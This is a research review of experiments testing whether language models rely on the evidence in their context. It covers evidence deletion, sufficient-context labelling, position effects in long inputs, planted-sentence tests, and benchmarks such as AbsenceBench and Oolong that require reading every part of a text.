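Attribution by ablation suggests a less favourable reading of Lei and Liu's results. If deleting a sentence changes neither the answer nor its probability, the model didn't need that sentence for the answer, however much the probabilities of unlikely words changed. SELD is the better measure of whether a shortened context still contains its evidence, but the 53.9% is at least as informative about what the model used. As Lei and Liu acknowledge, their sample puts the measure behind that figure at a disadvantage because it includes only pairs with unchanged answers.

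### Correct answers from insufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines correct answers that models give without enough evidence. The paper calls a context sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't use a reference answer, so it applies to questions nobody has answered yet, and a sufficient context can support a wrong answer.

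The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test examples, labeled each context sufficient or insufficient. Leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Labeling errors can't explain much of this, because the published precision and recall imply that only 4 of the 53 test contexts that Gemini called insufficient were really sufficient.

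Joren and colleagues found several kinds of correct answer:

- Lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions or when there are only two options, such as which of two bands has more members.
- Answers that combine the context with memory. One context lists the actresses in a film but not the role that one of them played in a television series. A model that remembers the series can supply the role.
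- Correct guesses about what an ambiguous question means.
- Answers that the model already knew in full.

They give conflicting accounts of how much memory matters, writing in one place that it explains only part of the result and in another that it mostly explains it. To support the first claim, they report that many correct answers remain after they exclude questions a model can answer without any context. But that filter works only if models try to answer without context. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no context and only 18.6% when it had one, so the filter may miss many questions that such a model could have answered from memory.

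Lei and Liu ran a similar check on 751 pairs in which the model's answer hadn't changed even though the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer, or of a name linking the question to it. Without any context, the models answered 87 of these questions correctly (12%). Recalling the whole answer is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the answers didn't change, though the models may have remembered part of an answer and taken the rest from the context.

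Default guesses must explain some of the others. Without the evidence, someone who has never heard of Lang or Goss should still answer "No" when asked whether they were born in the same place, because most pairs of people were born in different places.

### Restoring the evidence

Another way to test a deletion is to ask questions whose evidence it removed. Yao and colleagues, whose shortened MultiRC passages appeared in the section on ten datasets, had the language model gpt-6-luna choose the quarter of each passage's sentences it most needed to answer one question. They then had it answer the other questions about the passage using only those sentences, though the evidence for many of these questions was in the deleted ones.

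They put some of the deleted evidence back and recorded how many answers recovered. Since any extra text might help, they also tried a placebo, which restored the same number of deleted sentences that weren't evidence for any question. The accuracies cover questions that had lost at least some evidence:

| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shortened passage | 68% |
| With a placebo added | 71% |
| With evidence restored | 78% |
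| Full passage | 89% |

Restoring evidence helped by seven points more than the placebo. This gap understates the importance of the evidence, because most passages had too few placebo sentences to match all the missing evidence, so Yao and colleagues restored only part of it. Shortening the passages had turned 2,795 correct answers into wrong ones. Among those whose questions got all their evidence back, 86% became correct again, compared with 21% for the placebo. Among those whose questions got only some back, the figures were 31% and 19%. Most of the benefit came from restoring all the evidence, as one would expect for a dataset whose questions depend on several sentences.

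Yao and colleagues' task was harder to do without evidence than Lei and Liu's, whose models only had to produce an answer and could guess. Here the model had to judge whether each proposed answer was correct given the passage, and its instructions defined "no" as either incorrect or unsupported. After a deletion, "no" could be the right response to the remaining text, but Yao and colleagues still scored it against the original labels. Some of the errors that the evidence reversed were therefore reasonable judgements about an incomplete passage.

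Yao and colleagues also compared texts with the same number of sentences, with or without the evidence for a claim. Including the evidence raised accuracy by 50.0 points on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, but by only 17.8 on Evidence Inference, whose claims concern clinical trials. The trial reports average 112 sentences and probably state their main findings more than once, so a finding may remain in the text after the sentences marked as evidence are deleted.

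Accuracy on FEVER can also easily mislead. With sentences chosen for one claim, the model recovered the original labels of other claims 25.2 points more often than with random deletion. The advantage disappeared when Yao and colleagues scored the model on what the remaining text supported, counting "not enough information" as correct for a claim that had lost all its evidence.

### Removing an indispensable example

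One way to avoid redundant evidence is to delete only text that nothing else can replace. Majmudar and Filatova looked for such load-bearing examples in linguistics olympiad puzzles. An example's Question Damage Score is the number of questions whose text or official answer includes a word found only in that example. The Pali example with *hoti* ("is") has a score of 2.

They deleted the highest-scoring example from each of 53 puzzles. In a separate test, they deleted a random example instead. They told three language models to use only the examples provided and to abstain when the information was insufficient. The table gives average accuracy, counting abstentions as wrong.

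| Model | Original puzzle | Random example deleted | Highest-scoring example deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% |

The drops are small, and Claude did worse after the random deletion than after the targeted one. But a deletion can affect only the questions that depend on the missing example. In the Pali puzzle, that is two questions out of eight, so even a model that relied completely on the examples could lose at most 25 points, and it would lose none if it was already getting those two questions wrong.

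Abstentions should be easier to interpret, but they were rare and didn't depend on how badly the deletion damaged the puzzle. GPT-5.4 never abstained on an altered puzzle, Gemini abstained twice, and Claude abstained 21 times, 10 after a random deletion and 11 after a targeted one. These counts exclude puzzles where the model also abstained on the original.

Gemini's results are the oddest. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as high on an altered version as on the original, even though it had classified that version as unsolvable when given the answer key. On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. Majmudar and Filatova suggest that some of the puzzles may have been in its training data, which is plausible because they are public. But 14 of the 21 cases are ties, and a tie can mean that Gemini answered the question affected by the deletion incorrectly in both versions.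 With only one run per version, some of the seven improvements could also be due to chance.

The deleted examples may not all be necessary either. One of the two Pali questions affected by the deletion asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*. A solver can get the words for "king", "village" and "god" from the puzzle and easily guess that the leftover word means "is". The other question asks for a Pali sentence that contains *hoti*, which nobody could work out from the remaining examples, so a model can write it only if it has learned some Pali elsewhere. An overall score combines both kinds of success, though only the second is evidence of memory.

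### How the choice of questions changes the result

The largest effect of deleting evidence comes from questions chosen because deletion had already changed a model's answers. Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, used HybridQA, whose questions combine a table with linked Wikipedia passages. They kept questions whose answer appeared in one linked passage and not in the table. They then picked 64 cases from earlier runs where a model had answered correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it in both of two separate comparisons.

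When they reran these cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, deleting the passage lowered exact match by 77.6 points. As a control, they deleted a different passage of similar length in 59 of the cases, and exact match was 96.0%, four points higher than with nothing deleted. The increase was probably because failed calls counted as wrong, and more calls failed when nothing was deleted (13 of 192, compared with 3 of 177).

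The 77.6-point difference is a real effect, since it persisted in new runs, where it could have shrunk if the first results had been luck. Without the passage, the model answered only 9 of the 64 questions correctly in at least two of three attempts. But the selection had excluded every question the model could answer without the passage, so the difference is weak evidence about the average question.

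Vohra and colleagues also have results for cases they didn't choose this way. They compared pairs of retrieved contexts in which only one contained the linked passage, and exact match was 28.6 to 31.0 points higher with it. In one of these comparisons, models scored 76.0% with the passage and 45.0% without it. The contexts differed in other ways too, so the passage may not account for the whole gap. Still, the two sets of results are compatible. If between 37% and 40% of questions behaved like the 64 chosen cases and the passage made no difference to the rest, the average effect would be

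0.37 × 77.6 = 28.7 to 0.40 × 77.6 = 31.0

Lei and Liu's pairs can be divided in a similar way. In 1,588 of them, the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a linking name, and the models' answers stayed the same in 47%. In the other 2,871, the answer or name still appeared elsewhere or an automatic check couldn't tell whether it did, and the models' answers stayed the same in 80%. So 2,306 of the 3,057 unchanged answers came from pairs where the deletion may have removed nothing essential.

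Yao and colleagues' 86% also comes from selected cases, because it counts only answers that had gone from right to wrong. Among all answers that were right with the full passage, 29% went wrong when a question lost some of its evidence, compared with 5% when it lost none. Most correct answers stayed correct, much as in Lei and Liu's experiment.

A model that seems unaffected by losing one evidence sentence may still depend heavily on the evidence as a whole. In a second experiment, Lei and Liu started from contexts that a compression program had cut to half their length. They removed either all the remaining words of the marked evidence sentences or the same number of other words, and filled the gaps so that the two versions were equally long. The models' F1 was 25 to 34 points lower when the evidence words were removed than when other words were. The questions came from the same pool as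 those in the single-sentence deletions, but only 38% of the question-model combinations allowed an exact match in length.

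## Long documents: position, length and tasks that need every part

Most of the passages discussed so far would fit on a page or two, but language models now accept far longer inputs. *The Position Curse* (2026) lists limits of 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1,050,000 for GPT-5.5, which is enough for several novels. A model may accept a text that long without being able to use all of it.

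### One answer document among twenty

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of long inputs in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. They placed this paragraph at different positions among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which a search program had picked as the most relevant Wikipedia passages without the answer. A response counted as correct if it contained any of the reference answers.

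Twenty documents came to roughly 3,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy by the position of the document containing the answer, and accuracy when the model got no documents or only that one.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents | Answer document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |
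| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% | 81.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 points as the document containing the answer moved from first to tenth place, then partly recovered at later positions, forming a U-shaped curve. At its lowest, accuracy was slightly lower than with no documents. That comparison is a little unfair, because the prompt with documents included an instruction to use only the search results, which may have made the model less likely to answer from memory.

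The other curves are less dramatic, with Claude and MPT varying by less than five points and LongChat mostly declining. MPT's score depends much more on whether distractors are present than on where the answer is. It scored 81.9% with the answer document alone and no more than 56.3% at any answer position with 19 distractors.

A model can still use the middle of a long input even if its accuracy dips there. MPT answered 52.2% of questions correctly when the answer was in the tenth document and 31.5% when it was given no documents, so it must often have used the tenth document.

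Liu and colleagues tested two other explanations for the U-shaped curve. It remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, so the models weren't failing only because the documents were alike. It also remained when they shuffled the distractors and told the models the order was random, so the models weren't just assuming that the best search results come first.

A third test removed natural language almost entirely. The models had to look up a random code in a list and return the code paired with it. With 300 pairs, the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 45.6% at the worst position. Putting the requested code before the list as well as after it raised the score to 100%. Models of this type process each word using only the text before it, so when the question comes last, they process the list without any information about which code is needed. But repeating the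 question hardly helped with the Wikipedia documents, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### How training can teach a preference for certain positions

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the U-shaped curve to the kinds of retrieval that models are trained to do. In their experiments, models trained on tasks that required recalling information over long distances favoured the start of the input, while models trained on tasks weighted towards recent information favoured the end. Training on both kinds of task produced the U-shaped curve.

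Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, work out what a model should learn from a set of training examples that each contain one answer document. Given a document *x* in place *j*, the ideal reader's belief that it holds the answer is proportional to

π(*j*) × *F*(*x*) / *G*ⱼ(*x*)

where π(*j*) is how often the answer was in place *j* during training, *F*(*x*) is how probable such a text is for an answer document, and *G*ⱼ(*x*) is how probable it is for a distractor in that place. If the answer is equally often in every place and the distractors are in random order, π and *G* are the same everywhere and position drops out.

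Training examples built from search results are different, because the distractors that look most promising come first. Suppose that half of answer documents look as promising as *x*, but only 25% of distractors near the start and 5% near the end do. The ratio is then 0.5/0.25 = 2 near the start and 0.5/0.05 = 10 near the end, so the same document should get five times as much weight near the end. A model that learns this will weight its training documents correctly but make mistakes where documents are ordered differently, much like the SQuAD models that learned to look for answers in the first sentence.

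To remove the cue, Ma and colleagues put each answer document in a random place and shuffled the distractors. They then trained the model to give the answer it had already given when it saw the answer document alone. For Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, 2,287 examples were enough to change the curve. These are the results on 735 questions kept aside for the final test:

| Vicuna-7B | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
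|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
| After training | 55.1% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% | 65.7% |

The 14-point gain in tenth place is good evidence that the original model's weakness there wasn't a fixed limit of its design. The new curve slopes upwards, which the researchers attribute to how this model encodes the distance between words.

### Position in later models

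*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document test on newer models, with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500 and could easily be due to chance. Most of the curves still dipped slightly in the middle, and some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

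Their distractors were random documents, which made the test easier than the original. But the models of 2023 showed a U-shaped curve even with random distractors, so the flatter curves probably reflect a real improvement. More training on long texts may partly explain it. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Hunyuan-A13B's weakness in the middle of inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens shrank as it received more of this training.

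Twenty short documents take up very little of a million-token window, and the pattern can differ in longer inputs. *HELMET* (2024) extended the position test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. They often used information in the middle more easily than information at the start. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports large differences between models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth, while GPT-5-mini fell to about 80% at the exact midpoint. Claude 4.5 Haiku fell to nearly 50% in the middle on questions that required an inference.

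### Finding one planted sentence

Developers often test models on long inputs with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they plant a sentence in a long text and ask about it. For example, they might hide "The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1871" in a cookbook and ask when the lighthouse opened. Researchers use the same method to find retrieval heads.

If a model answers correctly wherever the planted sentence appears, it can access every part of the text. This doesn't show that it uses the whole text, because the answer depends on one sentence and the rest could be deleted without changing it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that a planted sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it.

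The question also usually repeats words from the planted sentence, so a model can find it by matching. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this overlap. In the paper's example, the planted sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to recognise the sentence as relevant. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

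Small open models lose much more. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has results for two of them on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering task:

| Model and task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conventional questions | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
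| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, conventional questions | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

When the input grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B both keep almost 90% of their score on the conventional questions. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B keeps 47% of its score and Qwen3-4B only 13%.

Not knowing enough about opera houses could explain these models' low scores at 4,000 tokens, but not why they do worse as the text gets longer. A method that adjusts the encoding of word positions to suit the question also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%, which suggests the model knew many of the connections it had missed.

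NoLiMa makes the planted sentence harder to find, but the answer still depends on that sentence alone. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) makes guessing harder by requiring models to answer and cite the planted sentence. In some versions, the researchers plant another sentence that either states the connecting fact or contradicts real-world knowledge. The contradictory version should help distinguish answers based on the text from answers based on memory.

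### United Nations reports with and without the document

Planted sentences are artificial, so other researchers write questions about real documents. For these, they need to check that models can't answer from memory. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, did this for multiple-choice questions on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages. The average accuracy of 12 models from 2025 was 0.73 with the report and 0.31 without it. With four options, chance is 0.25, so above-chance retention is

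R = 100 × (0.31 − 0.25) / (0.73 − 0.25) = 12.5

The models in the section on exam questions retained 36 to 59 on RACE, so MGAL's questions depend much more on the text. The questions that models could answer without the report tended to concern well-known facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria. One model answered 2030 again when asked when a less famous initiative began, but the report's answer was 2016.

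This control shows that models used the reports, but it can't show how much of each report they used. Li, Xu and colleagues ran it on questions written by GPT-4, which had based each question on a single paragraph of a long report, so that paragraph should be enough to answer it.

MGAL also has questions that draw on two paragraphs, and the models did about as well on those as on the single-paragraph questions (72.6%, compared with 73.1%). This is weak evidence that they combine distant information easily, because the published examples name the paragraphs to consult, which removes most of the search. One asks what paragraphs 16 and 18 reveal about the organisation's approach to achieving goals, and the options are innovation, independence, collaboration and competition. Many people would choose "collaboration" without opening the report, so the no-document control would have been more useful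 on these questions than on the single-paragraph ones.

Position still affected accuracy in these tests. Models answered the questions least accurately when the evidence was in the middle of the report. In another task, models chose sentences to fill blanks throughout a report, with the instructions at the end. Moving the instructions improved accuracy on the blanks near their new position and lowered it on those further away.

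### Saying what is missing

A task needs the whole text if any line could change the answer. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) built such a task in *AbsenceBench*. The model gets a document, then a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. With the lighthouse passage, the copy might go straight from the keepers' names to the whale oil, and the answer would be the missing sentence about the clockmaker and the baker.

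The benchmark has 4,302 such pairs, made from poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. An original and its copy average 5,000 tokens together, which is short by current standards. The score is F1 over lines, so a model loses credit for missing lines it fails to report and for lines it wrongly reports as missing. The table shows six of the results, all for models from 2025 or earlier.

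| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A model that copied out a whole poem would find every missing line with a precision of about 0.1, for an F1 of 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18. Mixtral scores well below that on poems, though a short computer program could do the task perfectly.

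The models did worse on longer poems. In a linear fit, length explained an average of 55% of the variation in three models' scores on poems, but only 19% on numbers and 8% on code. The decline was already visible below 5,000 tokens, a length at which models have little trouble finding planted sentences.

Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines from 0 to 50% and found that, surprisingly, models scored lower when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that heavier deletion leaves longer gaps, so a model can recite several missing lines in a row instead of stopping and starting.

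The use of F1 as the score may explain part of the result. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly reports 5% of the lines that are still there. In a text of 1,000 lines with 500 missing, it lists 400 correct lines and 25 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.86. With only 50 missing, it lists 40 correct lines and about 48 wrong ones, and its F1 falls to 0.58, even though it is equally good at comparing lines in both cases. Reporting misses and false alarms separately would show how much of the effect is not due to the score.

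The researchers also tried the reverse task, finding lines added to a text. Three models scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. But the added lines came from *Harry Potter*, so they would stand out in a poem or a program even to someone who hadn't seen the original. Adding lines from a similar poem would have been a fairer comparison.

Fu and colleagues think deletions are hard to detect because a missing line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The gains fit the explanation, but the marker would also make the task easier for any reader, because it shows where lines are missing and how many.

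*The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) ran similar tests on newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, using one task to detect missing text and another to detect insertions. The models did worst when the text was partly broken up, and better when it was natural or uniformly fragmented. This drop was larger on the missing-text task.

### Judging a novel and counting across a transcript

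Comparing two copies line by line requires the whole text but hardly any understanding of it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* uses a task that requires more understanding. People who had read a novel wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. A model that always answers "true" gets one claim in each pair wrong. Because the writers had read the whole book, their claims are more likely to be broad, but a single chapter may still be enough to settle some of them.

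Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) designed the *Oolong* benchmark to require the whole text. In the synthetic half, the input is a long list of short texts, each with a date and a user. The questions concern a property that isn't written down, such as whether each text is positive or negative. To count the positive ones, a model has to classify every text and add up the results. The researchers chose easy classification tasks and removed items that two models both got wrong, so that errors would mostly come from handling the list.

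Correct exact counts are much better evidence that a model used every line than correct answers about which label is more common. Suppose 600 of 1,000 reviews are positive. A model that used only 100 of them, chosen at random, would correctly name the more common label about 98% of the time, but its estimate of the number of positive reviews would typically be off by about 30. *Oolong* multiplies the score by 0.75 for each unit of error, so that estimate would earn almost nothing.

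The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, at 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. Fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, which gave the researchers reliable answers. Not all of a transcript matters to each question, so the researchers tested whether searching it could replace reading it in full. On single episodes, GPT-5 scored about 59 with the full text and roughly 43 with a search tool, a gap of 16 points. On two episodes, the gap was 18 points. A poor search tool would also produce a gap, so this is only moderate evidence that the questions need the whole episode.

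Scores fell as inputs got longer, and most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. On the synthetic tasks, Gemini 3 Pro began well ahead of the other models but was only about level with Claude Sonnet by 256,000 tokens. The main difficulty was selecting and counting the relevant items rather than classifying them. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside every item, four models improved by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger on longer inputs.

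In many of the failures, the model gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro left 45% of the questions unanswered because it ran out of room while reasoning. GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or 37% of the total. The newer GPT-5.2 attempted 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or 17% of the total. GPT-5.2 scored lower overall because it refused more often. Its higher accuracy on the questions it attempted may be partly because those questions were easier.

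DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing on the synthetic tasks. It seemed to label every item before deciding which ones the question was about, and in 56.3% of the responses examined it never reached an answer. These unfinished responses are not evidence that the model skipped most of the text.
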